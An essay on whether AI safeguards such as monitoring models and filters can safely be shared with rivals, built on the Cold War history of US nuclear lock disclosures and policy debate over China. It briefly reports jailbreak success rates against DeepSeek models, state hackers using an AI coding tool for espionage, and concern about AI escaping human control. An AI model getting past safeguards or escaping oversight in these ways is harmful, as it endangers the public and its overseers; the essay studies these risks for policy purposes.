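# Designing AI safeguards that can be safely handed to an adversary

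## How the United States told the Soviet Union about its nuclear locks

A safeguard is a device, program or procedure that prevents accidental, unauthorized or harmful use of a dangerous system. Builders usually keep safeguards secret, along with the rest of the system. In a well-known exception during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union how it locked its nuclear weapons. It did so between 1961 and 1963, in print, in public remarks and in conversation, and American officials hoped that the Soviets would copy the idea.

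A state has reason to help make the weapons aimed at its own cities safer, because they could go off without an enemy leader ordering an attack. Deterrence may dissuade the leader, but it does nothing about a warhead that falls off a truck or a colonel who fires without orders. A government in a crisis may also mistake an accident for an attack and respond to it as one, as Ding (2024) points out in *Keep your enemies safer*. Harold Agnew, a physicist who worked on the first American locks and later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said of the locks, "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this." He had India, Pakistan, China and Iran in mind.

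The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). The party that shares a safeguard (the giver) and the rival that receives it (the recipient) could be states or competing companies. Three kinds of AI safeguard are candidates for sharing. An authorization gate blocks an action until someone with the right key or authority approves it. A tripwire is a preset sign of danger, such as a test result, that triggers a halt or a review. A monitoring model is an AI model that reads another model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks the harmful ones. To judge whether any of these could be shared with a rival as safely as the nuclear locks were, one has to know what made the locks safe to share, and so roughly how they worked.

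### What the locks were for

Nuclear engineers try to prevent both accidental detonation, caused by a fire, a crash or a short circuit, and unauthorized use, in which someone deliberately uses a weapon without authority. Ding calls the devices that guard against accidents "safety technologies" and those that guard against unauthorized use "security technologies." The United States told the Soviets about both kinds.

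One safety device, the environmental sensing device, lets a warhead arm only after it has gone through the conditions of a real flight. A missile warhead undergoes strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration as it reenters the atmosphere. A warhead that rolls off a loading truck does not go through this sequence, so it stays unarmed. Accidental arming was a real danger. In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two large nuclear bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the accident set off all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the bombs.

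A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon by blocking its arming until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists the people whom the lock must keep out: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's own allies. Concern about the allies was the original motive. In late 1960 a congressional party toured NATO bases where the United States kept nuclear weapons. On runways in Germany and Turkey, it found aircraft ready to take off with fully operational American bombs on board and a local pilot in the cockpit. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry in Germany said he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without American orders, and Agnew, who was with the party,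 told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The lock was originally a precaution against allies. This is relevant to the later decision to tell the Soviet Union about it, because the Soviet Union was never the main party the lock had to stop.

### How a PAL works

The weapons laboratories described a prototype in January 1961. A small decoder would sit deep inside the weapon, where nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart. A cable would connect it to a socket that a crew could reach from outside. The decoder's output switch would hold open one of the circuits needed to arm the weapon, and would close it only when the correct coded signal came through the cable. On many weapons, the open circuit would prevent the high-voltage unit that fires the detonators from charging. The code could be reset, so a code that someone learned would work only until it was changed.

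The first PALs, fielded in 1962, were coded switches that the military later called Category A. They came after simple combination locks, and several more categories followed.

| Category | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| A | One four-digit code | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; the crew plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
| B | One four-digit code | For bombs; fewer wires, so that a pilot could enter the code from the cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
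| C | Six digits | Lockout after too many wrong codes |
| D | Several six-digit codes | Different codes could unlock different groups of weapons; others served for training or to disable the weapon |
| F | Twelve digits | Repeated wrong codes disable the weapon as well as locking it |

A thief can beat a lock by guessing its code or by bypassing the lock. Longer codes and limited tries protect against guessing. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so someone able to enter one every five seconds would get through all of them in about fourteen hours. If the code instead had twelve digits and the weapon disabled itself after ten wrong entries (the real limit is not public), the thief would have about one chance in a hundred billion of guessing it.

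Preventing someone from bypassing the lock was the harder problem. The earliest PALs were attached to the weapon's wiring, and a skilled person could have wired around them fairly easily. Designers therefore buried the switch and disguised its appearance and markings. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone interfered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it would work. According to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), entering too many false codes or trying to bypass a Category D or F lock left the weapon inoperative until the plant rebuilt it. Experts believed at the time that even a thief with a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code. Exactly how the mechanism works is still classified.

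President Kennedy ordered PALs onto the American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (Executive Office of the President, 1962) includes the options that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave him in May, and the details of a crash program from early June. The work was slow for a crash program. *Document Library*, President and the Bomb's online archive on presidential control of nuclear weapons, includes a declassified order from March 1963 that assigned the project the highest national priority, and a declassified paper from August 1963 on a permissive link for the Minuteman intercontinental missile. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discovered in 1974 that many tactical weapons still had no PAL, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks.

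Accounts also differ on how seriously the Air Force took the locks it did install. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, said that until 1977 the unlock code for the Minuteman force was eight zeros, because commanders feared that the real codes would not reach them in time. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. Both statements can be true, since nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war.

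American officials described their nuclear locks to the Soviets when the program had barely begun, before the weapons with the strongest protection existed.

### Four disclosures

The first disclosure came in the *Saturday Evening Post*, a mass-circulation American magazine. Soviet diplomats could buy a copy, so the information could reach Moscow without anyone arranging to pass it on.

The second disclosure carried more weight because a senior official made it under his own name, whereas a magazine article might be a journalist's guess. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Defense Department, spoke about the locks at the International Arms Control Symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The conference was about restraining arsenals, and Senator Humphrey (1962) gave the address *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament* at its last general session,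 on December 20. In that setting, a Soviet reader of the proceedings would have seen the locks as one more proposal for making war less likely.

In 1963 the Americans raised the subject of nuclear locks with people who could ask questions, at the Pugwash conference and again at a meeting in Chicago. Pugwash was a series of unofficial meetings at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. It suited the purpose because its participants did not negotiate for their governments, so a Soviet scientist could take an idea home without having accepted anything from the United States.

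The Americans only talked about their locks. They did not hand any over, and they did not ask for a Soviet secret, an inspection or a promise in exchange. Ding treats the episode as a transfer of basic technologies and distinguishes it from later cases involving more complex devices.

### What the officials hoped for, and what worried them

McNaughton spoke less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, which had shown both governments how loosely they controlled some of their nuclear weapons. The American Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have PALs. Turkey controlled the missiles but not their warheads, and Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. The Soviet Union had meanwhile put nuclear missiles in Cuba, more than 9,000 kilometers from Moscow.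 Washington had little reason to be more confident in Moscow's commanders and allies during a crisis than in its own.

American officials reasoned that a Soviet lock would protect Americans. It would make it less likely that an officer in the field would start a war against the Soviet leader's wishes, though the leader could still start one deliberately. This benefit was greatest when relations were at their worst, because that is when weapons are out of storage and people are most ready to believe that an attack has begun.

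The same officials saw a drawback in that locks could bring Soviet forces closer to firing while improving control over them. A leadership that does not trust its controls has a reason to keep its forces at low readiness, for instance by storing warheads away from their launchers. This slows a launch in a crisis, which benefits an opponent. A leadership with a lock it trusts can bring the whole force to full alert sooner, because doing so no longer means handing usable weapons to hundreds of officers.

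This was more than speculation, because something similar had happened in the United States. The American military resisted PALs for years because it feared that a lock would fail in wartime and disliked losing independence. Commanders were eventually persuaded partly because PALs let them disperse weapons more widely in times of tension, making the weapons harder for the Soviets to destroy or capture, while Washington kept control of their use. The locks had made a more forward posture acceptable to the American side, and there was no obvious reason why Soviet generals would think differently.

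### Did the Soviets copy the locks?

There is little evidence that the Soviets adopted nuclear locks, or that they did so because of what Americans told them. Historians have mostly established what the Americans offered. Stein and Feaver, and the political scientist Dan Caldwell in "Permissive Action Links" (1987), documented American offers of PAL information to other nuclear powers, which can be traced through American files and memories. Evidence of adoption would be in Soviet files, and little of that record is open.

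The limited evidence conflicts on whether the Soviet Union adopted similar locks. The United States approached the Soviets about permissive action links (PALs) again in 1971, and some accounts treat this as the first approach, which suggests that the earlier disclosures had made little impression. By one account, the Soviet Union then developed a similar system. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the Soviets were not interested and never had PALs of their own, relying instead on "people watching people who watched still other people." General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba, implied in a 1994 book that Soviet forces did at some point have technical controls.

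The end of the Soviet Union provides the best evidence that Gribkov was nearer the truth, at least for the later years. Ukraine was left with the world's third largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not use it, because the weapons depended on electronic locks and a command system that Russia controlled. Late Soviet weapons therefore had coded locks of some sort. But Ukraine became independent almost thirty years after the Ann Arbor speech, and the Soviet government was so preoccupied with central control that it had its own reasons to want such locks. The American disclosures may have started the work, sped it up, or made no difference, and nobody has produced a document that settles the question.

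### Five tests for a safe gift

The case is useful even if it is unclear what the Soviets did. American officials judged in advance that the risk of telling them about the locks was acceptable. Five features of the locks made that judgment reasonable, and each can serve as a test for another safeguard.

1. Disclosure: knowing the design does not help anyone defeat the giver's own device.
2. Spillover: the safeguard adds little to the rival's power.
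3. Transfer: a description is enough for the rival to make the safeguard work.
4. Trust: the rival can build and inspect its own.
5. Net risk: the giver gains even if it gets nothing in return, and even after the rival has adjusted its behavior.

A pure safety device passes the disclosure test easily. An environmental sensing device guards against gravity, fire and stray current, and publishing its design makes none of these more dangerous. American engineers have usually treated the "unique signal" as unclassified. This is a special pattern of pulses that a weapon needs for arming and that no accident is likely to imitate. A PAL faces an intelligent opponent, so its protection depends on keeping the code secret while the principle becomes known. The PALs of 1962 passed by a smaller margin than later ones because they depended partly on concealment, and a complete wiring diagram would have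 helped a thief. But the Americans disclosed the idea and not the diagram, and they disclosed it to a country that already had a large arsenal and so had little to gain from a stolen American bomb. A terrorist group would have gained far more, which may be why the details are still secret. At the level of detail the Americans shared, the case clearly met the test.

It clearly met the second test too. Safety techniques sometimes bring capability spillover, a gain in general power or usefulness as a side effect. A coded switch in an arming circuit does not increase a bomb's yield or a missile's range or accuracy, so fitting one to every Soviet warhead would not have let the Soviets destroy any more targets. This is less certain for advanced locks, which sit so deep in the weapon that explaining them might reveal something about the weapon itself. That possibility influenced the later American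 decision to refuse China, but the disclosures of 1961–63 did not go nearly that deep.

A country that could design a hydrogen bomb could presumably build a coded switch once someone had explained its purpose. The hard part of creating the first PAL was thinking of it and then persuading the generals. Ding argues that rivals can share simple devices this way, but that complex ones require tacit knowledge, which cannot be fully written down and which people learn by working together. The later dealings with France, China, Pakistan and Russia depended largely on that difference. The description given to the Soviets was probably sufficient, but the only proof would be a working device that their engineers had built from it, and no one can show that they built one.

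The Soviets hardly needed to trust the Americans, because they never had to install anything American. A lock made in the United States could have contained a back door, a hidden way for the maker of a device to spy on it, disable it or control it, and no Soviet general would have allowed it near a warhead. A description of a lock cannot hide that kind of back door. Soviet engineers would have chosen their own switch, set their own codes and tested the result on a dummy weapon before using it on a real one. If the Americans had lied about the design, the Soviets would probably have lost only some laboratory time.

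The disclosures easily passed the first half of the last and most demanding test. The Americans asked for nothing, and a Soviet lock would have protected them whether or not the Soviets ever told them anything useful. The second half is harder because the Soviets might have responded to safer weapons by taking more risks with them, which is called risk compensation. Suppose that a lock halves the chance, on any given day of full alert, that some officer launches without orders. If the Soviets then spend three times as many days on full alert, the total risk of an unauthorized launch rises by half, and both sides also have less time to think. Nobody in 1962 could say how strong this effect would be, but the danger was limited because both the gain and the loss depended on the Soviets building the locks. If they ignored the disclosures, the Americans had given up almost nothing. Building the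 locks would create the alert problem, but it would also provide protection on ordinary days as well as in a crisis. American officials thought this was a good bet and repeated it in 1971. They were probably right, but the records of Soviet alert practices and lock designs that would prove it are missing.

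## The case for sharing safeguards with a rival, and the case for withholding them

Despite the earlier disclosures to the Soviet Union, the Clinton administration decided in the early 1990s not to share PALs with China, and the Bush administration decided after the attacks of September 2001 not to share them with Pakistan. Sanger and Broad (2007), in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, report that many of the government's nuclear experts wanted Pakistan to have them. Officials who opposed sharing feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. Government lawyers concluded that helping Pakistan's weapons program, even with protective equipment, would break American and international law. Agnew complained that refusals like these made the world more dangerous, and said that anyone who joins the nuclear club should get help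 with locks.

People who write about AI now have much the same dispute, usually over whether to share safeguards with China. Some favor sharing because they worry about accidents and misuse that cross borders. Opponents worry that China would gain more than the safeguards themselves.

### The case for sharing

Agnew's only condition for sharing locks was that a country already had nuclear weapons. Refusing locks to such a country leaves its weapons in place and makes them easier for a rogue officer or a thief to use. The rule is harder to apply to a country that might still give up its weapons. After Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998, the Clinton administration hoped to persuade it to disarm, and offering locks would have looked like acceptance. This problem doesn't arise with AI, because China already builds some of the most advanced systems in the world and nobody expects it to stop.

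Jason Matheny, a former director of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, applied the idea to AI when he called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI," a phrase that Ding quotes. The phrase describes what the safeguard should do but gives little detail about how it would work. Matheny was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise it on AI and defense. His work there mostly concerned allies. On the podcast Eye on AI (2020), he discussed a multilateral working group to help friendly countries' AI systems work together.

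NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons. It also finds little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures for making such weapons safe, and warns that unchecked use of the weapons could accidentally escalate a conflict. If both judgments are right, autonomous weapons will be built, and careless testing by China or Russia will put the United States at risk too. The commission wanted the United States to "double down" on features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon, roughly as a PAL does for a bomb. Ding cites the commission as being in favor of sharing such features with rivals.

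In another chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, NSCAI recommended "targeted disentanglement" from China and held that the United States could compete without ending all joint AI research.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer try to define what an American expert could safely tell a Chinese one, a question that Matheny's phrase and the commission's recommendation leave open. The essay starts from the weakness of Chinese safeguards. In US government tests, R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American models. R1-0528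 is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it. Criminals anywhere, including in the United States, can therefore exploit its weaknesses.

Knight and Singer would have the two countries discuss how to look for dangers, but not what they find. For safeguards, they would allow discussion of tools that sit outside the model, but not of its inner workings.

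| Subject | What the two countries could discuss | What each should keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses | How to set up experiments, use other AI models as attackers and test AI that browses or writes code | The specific tactics that make a model misbehave |
| Laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make dangerous substances | Laboratory security, and harmless experiments that can stand in for dangerous ones | Methods of getting the most help out of a model, and the biological or chemical knowledge that makes it dangerous |
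| Safeguards | Content filters, limits on what a model may execute, restrictions on use | Anything that requires access to the model's inner workings |

The DeepSeek figures show that a gap existed, but not why. Knight and Singer themselves report that Chinese regulators long concentrated on political content and that companies shaped their models accordingly. A company that can train a model to avoid forbidden political subjects probably has most of what it needs to train it to refuse requests for malware. If so, DeepSeek lacked a reason to do so more than it lacked a method, and teaching it American methods would have changed little. Knight and Singer answer that Chinese priorities are widening. An official Chinese safety framework from September 2025 covers weapons development and AI that escapes human control. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had tested 18 language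 models for seven kinds of serious risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel," which asks for less than a common set of practices (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). Each country makes its own systems safer, whatever the other does, because it fears the consequences of failing to. The two also share some information about new threats and about good ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Binding agreements would be welcome but aren't required. Sheehan accepts that some useful techniques will also make Chinese models slightly more capable, and would share them anyway if the gain in safety is much larger.

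Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation usually shows whether those officials have thought hard about it. Agnew's rule leaves out this benefit to the United States. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume that it is taking none, which gives them a reason to cut their own. Sheehan would also learn from China's four years of detailed AI regulation, which includes compulsory registration and testing of models, though he would not copy the parts that conflict with free speech. He rules out loosening American controls on chip exports in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he doubts that a government making a half-hearted concession would make real progress on safety.

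Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, shares the basic view. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that neither country can safely race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers. He points to the joint statement of November 2024 in which Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

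### The case for withholding

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, makes a careful case against technical sharing while accepting most of what Agnew believed. It takes the PAL precedent seriously and agrees that safer Chinese systems would protect Americans. (Matheny was by then RAND's president, so people at RAND evidently held both views.) The commentary objects that AI safety techniques, unlike locks, can often make a system more capable. A technique that makes an AI system more reliable or easier to steer may also make it more useful, and a test for a dangerous skill can help to train that skill. China might then use the improved systems against the United States and its allies.

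RAND also worries that if safeguards made AI more controllable, China would put it into military and other high-stakes uses before it was dependable. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks.

RAND would nonetheless keep talking to China. It recommends subjects that give away little technical detail:

- ways of managing risk inside an organization;
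- "red lines," the points at which a system's abilities or behavior call for greater concern;
- commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will take that precaution";
- the reporting of incidents;
- the practical business of running a government safety institute.

The United States might be the one to benefit from sharing incident-reporting practices. All three AI regulations that China had in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how it should work. RAND also draws a lesson about timing from the nuclear record. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before the subject of locks came up, and RAND thinks the lack of similar contacts later hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. A government that might want to share a safeguard in an emergency should therefore get to know the other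 side's experts well beforehand.

This argument supports withholding devices and methods, but it is compatible with much of what Sheehan proposes. He says that if direct technical exchanges look too risky, the talks can shift to broader approaches to testing. RAND's position is further from Knight and Singer's. They would discuss the design of filters and red-team experiments, which RAND would probably count as technical matters and avoid.

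Singer also co-wrote a more cautious study, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). It examines how joint safety research might advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. For example, tests of whether a model can help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons could expose sensitive information, because writing a realistic test requires knowing which steps are hard, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret for good reason.

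Other critics oppose any AI agreement with China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favors such agreements because it intends to break them while American law holds American companies to them. They add that China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so rules that slow everyone down help it catch up. They also argue that inspectors could not detect cheating, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot see whether an AI model is drafting a legal brief or a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as it can.

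Much of this is an argument against treaties, and the American disclosures of 1961–63 involved no treaty. A country that gives away a safeguard and asks for nothing in return may waste its effort, but the recipient cannot cheat because it has promised nothing. So the giver does not have to verify anything to benefit, though it would like to know whether the recipient used the safeguard.

One of their historical examples does apply to gifts. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a program to spread nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Dodge and Hochberg note that some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programs. The recipients had gained general nuclear know-how, which is useful for both power stations and bombs, whereas nobody could have built a bomb from a description of a PAL. The example therefore supports RAND's worry about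 dual use, and it counts against sharing any AI safeguard that mainly conveys general know-how rather than a way to lock a system.

Dodge and Hochberg also accuse China of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China, they argue, uses its access to the best American models to train its own, and then releases these openly in a way that damages the American companies' business. (Claude, an American model made by Anthropic, wrote most of that part of their article, as they disclose at the end.)

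Their evidence is uneven. They write that DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models despite a prohibition, but they cite no source. They do cite reporting that customers in China reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and used them to train AI models for sale to Chinese users, although OpenAI had nominally barred the region.

One reason to withhold safeguards is that companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, would presumably also study a donated filter or test for anything that might improve their own models. But distillation is also a reason to share, because a model trained this way can pick up the original's skills without the filters and monitors that the original's maker runs around it. If Chinese companies are already copying the abilities, the United States has more reason to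 want them to copy the safeguards as well.

### Would the rival find it anyway?

Withholding a safeguard is pointless if the rival already has it or will soon have it. RAND concedes that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of what American researchers discover, so secrecy may only delay them. But it thinks a delay of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

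Withholding much safety work would no longer delay a rival, because the work is already public. One of RAND's examples of a dual-use technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017. The article *MAD problem* reports that some of China's biggest laboratories, including Baidu, have adopted open-source code that Anthropic developers wrote to govern how AI agents communicate. This code is closer to infrastructure than to a safeguard, but its adoption shows that Chinese companies will use helpful American work that is freely available, without any government arranging it.

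Chinese laboratories also do safety research, as the Shanghai tests show. Sheehan thinks the next advance in testing may come as easily from China as from the United States, and if it comes from China, Americans will want the channel to be open.

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer on economics and technology, goes further in *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026). After a reporting trip to four Chinese cities, he was convinced that the race was a dead heat. He found that Chinese firms were getting around American chip controls by renting data-center capacity abroad, and he concluded that a country unable to stop its rival should work with it. "Dead heat" is too strong, because the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, a lead of the kind RAND wants to protect.

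The claim that China will find everything anyway weakens the case for sharing as much as the case for withholding. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would need nine months to build a good monitoring model by itself. If an American company gives it one today, the laboratory's systems will be better supervised for those nine months. If the company refuses, the laboratory will spend those nine months without any general improvement that would have come with the model. A shorter delay would reduce the benefits of both sharing and refusing. The decision therefore depends on how much protection the safeguard provides compared with how much power it adds, and on what the laboratory is building during the delay.

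The claim also applies to only part of what a giver might share. Laboratories publish many of their methods, but they generally keep private their trained filters, their collections of successful attacks and details of how they run their defenses. Withholding can still work for these. This is a problem for Knight and Singer, because the subjects they list as safe are mostly general approaches. A capable Chinese researcher may already know most of those from published papers, while the details that would save a laboratory months of work are often the ones Knight and Singer would withhold. They reply that even general discussion would be worthwhile, since neither country can yet stop a skilled attacker and current safeguards block too many legitimate requests. That is plausible, but the benefit is smaller than a reader might expect from the word "sharing".

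Dodge and Hochberg's policy of denial is more likely to work for physical goods. They cite estimates that the West's control of the crucial parts of the chip industry has a half-life of five to ten years, given good enforcement. A safety method that fits in a paper or a code repository will not stay exclusive for nearly that long. A government could therefore share filters with a rival and still be consistent in restricting its access to chips.

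### What Beijing asks for

Chinese statements about sharing go well beyond safeguards, and Beijing wants more than the Americans who favor sharing mean to offer. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the proposals cover international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and are an attempt to write the rules while speeding the flow of technology to China and its allies. The proposals could also be read less harshly, as the usual requests of a country that is behind in chips and models.

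Chinese scholars have made narrower proposals. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the science: misuse by people outside government, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. The center considers the first category the most promising place to begin, especially AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. A commentary on the website China-US Focus, citing Knight and Singer, likewise calls for the two governments to track and neutralize harmful AI agents created by malicious third parties.

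Starting with safeguards against nonstate groups makes sense for both governments. Neither has to admit that its own laboratories are dangerous or let the other inspect its military systems, and both lose if a terrorist succeeds. The nuclear parallel is also closest here, since permissive action links (PALs) were also designed to stop unauthorized users.

Cyberattacks are a harder case than the Tsinghua proposal implies, because governments carry them out too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. A government that benefits from such operations may want safeguards to stop criminals but not its own hackers. Biological weapons are a better starting point, since an engineered disease could easily spread back to the country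 that released it.

### The facts in dispute

On some practical matters the two sides are close. RAND recommends incident reporting as a subject for talks. So does Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, who favors much broader cooperation. ITIF summarizes his proposal, published in the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*, as joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, without any need for the two countries to align their laws. Apart from Dodge and Hochberg, whose quarrel is with China's aims, the writers differ mainly over five points of fact:

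1. How much someone who knows a safeguard's design can do to defeat the giver's own version of it. Knight and Singer think that general designs are safe to discuss and that specific tactics are not, but this depends on how much of a safeguard's strength comes from secrecy.
2. How much general capability comes with the safeguard. RAND believes that for many technical methods it is too much to risk. Sheehan believes that experts can pick out methods whose effect on safety is far larger.
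3. How long the rival would need to develop the safeguard without help. For a published method the answer may be no time at all, and for a trained filter or a well-run testing program it could be many months.
4. Whether the rival lacks the safeguard because it does not know how to build one or because it does not want one. A gift helps only in the first case, and then only if the rival is willing to install something that came from an opponent.
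5. Whether the rival would use its AI more aggressively once it had better control of it. RAND fears that it would. Sheehan expects that contact between the two sides would ease some of the pressure to race, which could pull the other way.

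## The view that it depends on the device

Both camps in the AI dispute argue mostly about what China wants, what it lacks and what it would do with help. But a rival's hostility alone does not explain the nuclear record well. American officials described the locks on their nuclear weapons, known as PALs, to the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were about as bad as they ever got. The United States traded heavily with China in the 1990s, and Pakistan was a partner in the war against al-Qaeda after September 2001, yet Washington refused PALs to both.

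Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attributes the difference to the device. An official could explain the idea of the 1962 lock in a speech. By the 1990s, an engineer explaining why nobody could bypass the lock would also have had to explain a good deal about the weapon around it.

### Why a complex safeguard is harder to give away

A competent engineer who hears the idea behind a simple device can work out the rest. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, such as which parts fail in practice and which test results to distrust, and the giver's engineers may have to work with the recipient's for months or years to pass it on.

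That much contact between weapons designers puts secrets at risk. A government will allow it only if it trusts its own people not to reveal too much, and the engineers will be frank only if they believe their counterparts want a safer weapon and aren't seeking other information. Ding concludes that enemies can share simple safeguards with almost no trust, but that sharing complex ones requires an established relationship between the two scientific communities.

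He tests this on four cases in which the United States was the giver, using archives and 20 interviews.

| Recipient | Safeguard at issue | Contact between experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The basic idea of a coded lock | A few meetings | The Americans explained it |
| China, 1990–99 | Modern PALs | Nine visits by American scientists, then a break | The Americans refused |
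| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern PALs | Little | The Americans supplied basic equipment but no PALs |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and storage | Years of joint work | The two sides developed equipment together |

Four cases can show that the explanation is plausible, but they can't rule out many others. The only simple device in the set is also the only one from before 1970, when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty came into force, so the cases can't separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the treaty. Interviews are also prone to bias here, because scientists who spent years building friendships abroad are likely to believe that the friendships mattered. The Soviet case counts as a success only in that the Americans made the offer, since nobody knows what the Soviets did with it.

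### China: asking for locks and getting none

Chinese weapons scientists wanted PALs well before 1990. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes how Harold Agnew, by then retired from Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, citing the Nonproliferation Treaty. That was a weak reason, because the treaty's ban on assistance covers only states without nuclear weapons, and the treaty counts China among the states that have them.

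The requests continued through the 1990s. By Ding's account, Americans worried that teaching China to build a modern lock would also teach it to pick American ones. A lock that disables the weapon when it detects tampering has to distinguish tampering from ordinary handling. Anyone who knows how it does this also knows roughly what a thief could do without setting it off. The 1962 lock had no such mechanism to reveal.

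China probably needed the help. In 1994, Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had built their weapons mainly for reliability and relied on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety," a design property that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the explosive goes off by accident at any single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.

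Neither of these is a device that one country could hand to another. One-point safety comes from the design of the warhead's core, and a designer who switches to a less sensitive explosive may have to rework the warhead around it. Helping China with either would have meant helping it design warheads. China eventually succeeded with the explosives on its own, in a test in July 1996. According to a recent history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, that test belonged to a series that also gave China lighter and smaller warheads. Because the same tests made the weapons both safer and more capable, an outsider would have had trouble helping with safety alone.

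Hecker planned to build trust before discussing weapons. The laboratories would start with basic science, move on to protecting and accounting for nuclear materials, and turn to weapons safety once people knew each other. In October 1994 he took four colleagues to the Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang, where they found their hosts candid and curious. He learned much later that the laboratory had conducted a nuclear test that same week, which Zhang describes as a step toward missiles with several warheads. The hosts may have sincerely wanted to cooperate, but they kept the test secret, as Americans in their position would have.

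The State Department then confined the program to nonproliferation and safeguards on nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. The permitted work went reasonably well. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine technologies for protecting nuclear materials into one system. But the American weapons scientists lost touch with their Chinese counterparts, whom they would have needed for any work on locks.

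The program ended with the Cox report, which a committee of the House of Representatives completed in January 1999. The committee had set out to investigate American satellite companies that launched on Chinese rockets, but it also concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage, but thought the Chinese had more likely used it to inform their own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also thought the contacts between laboratories might be valuable for safety. China still broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories.

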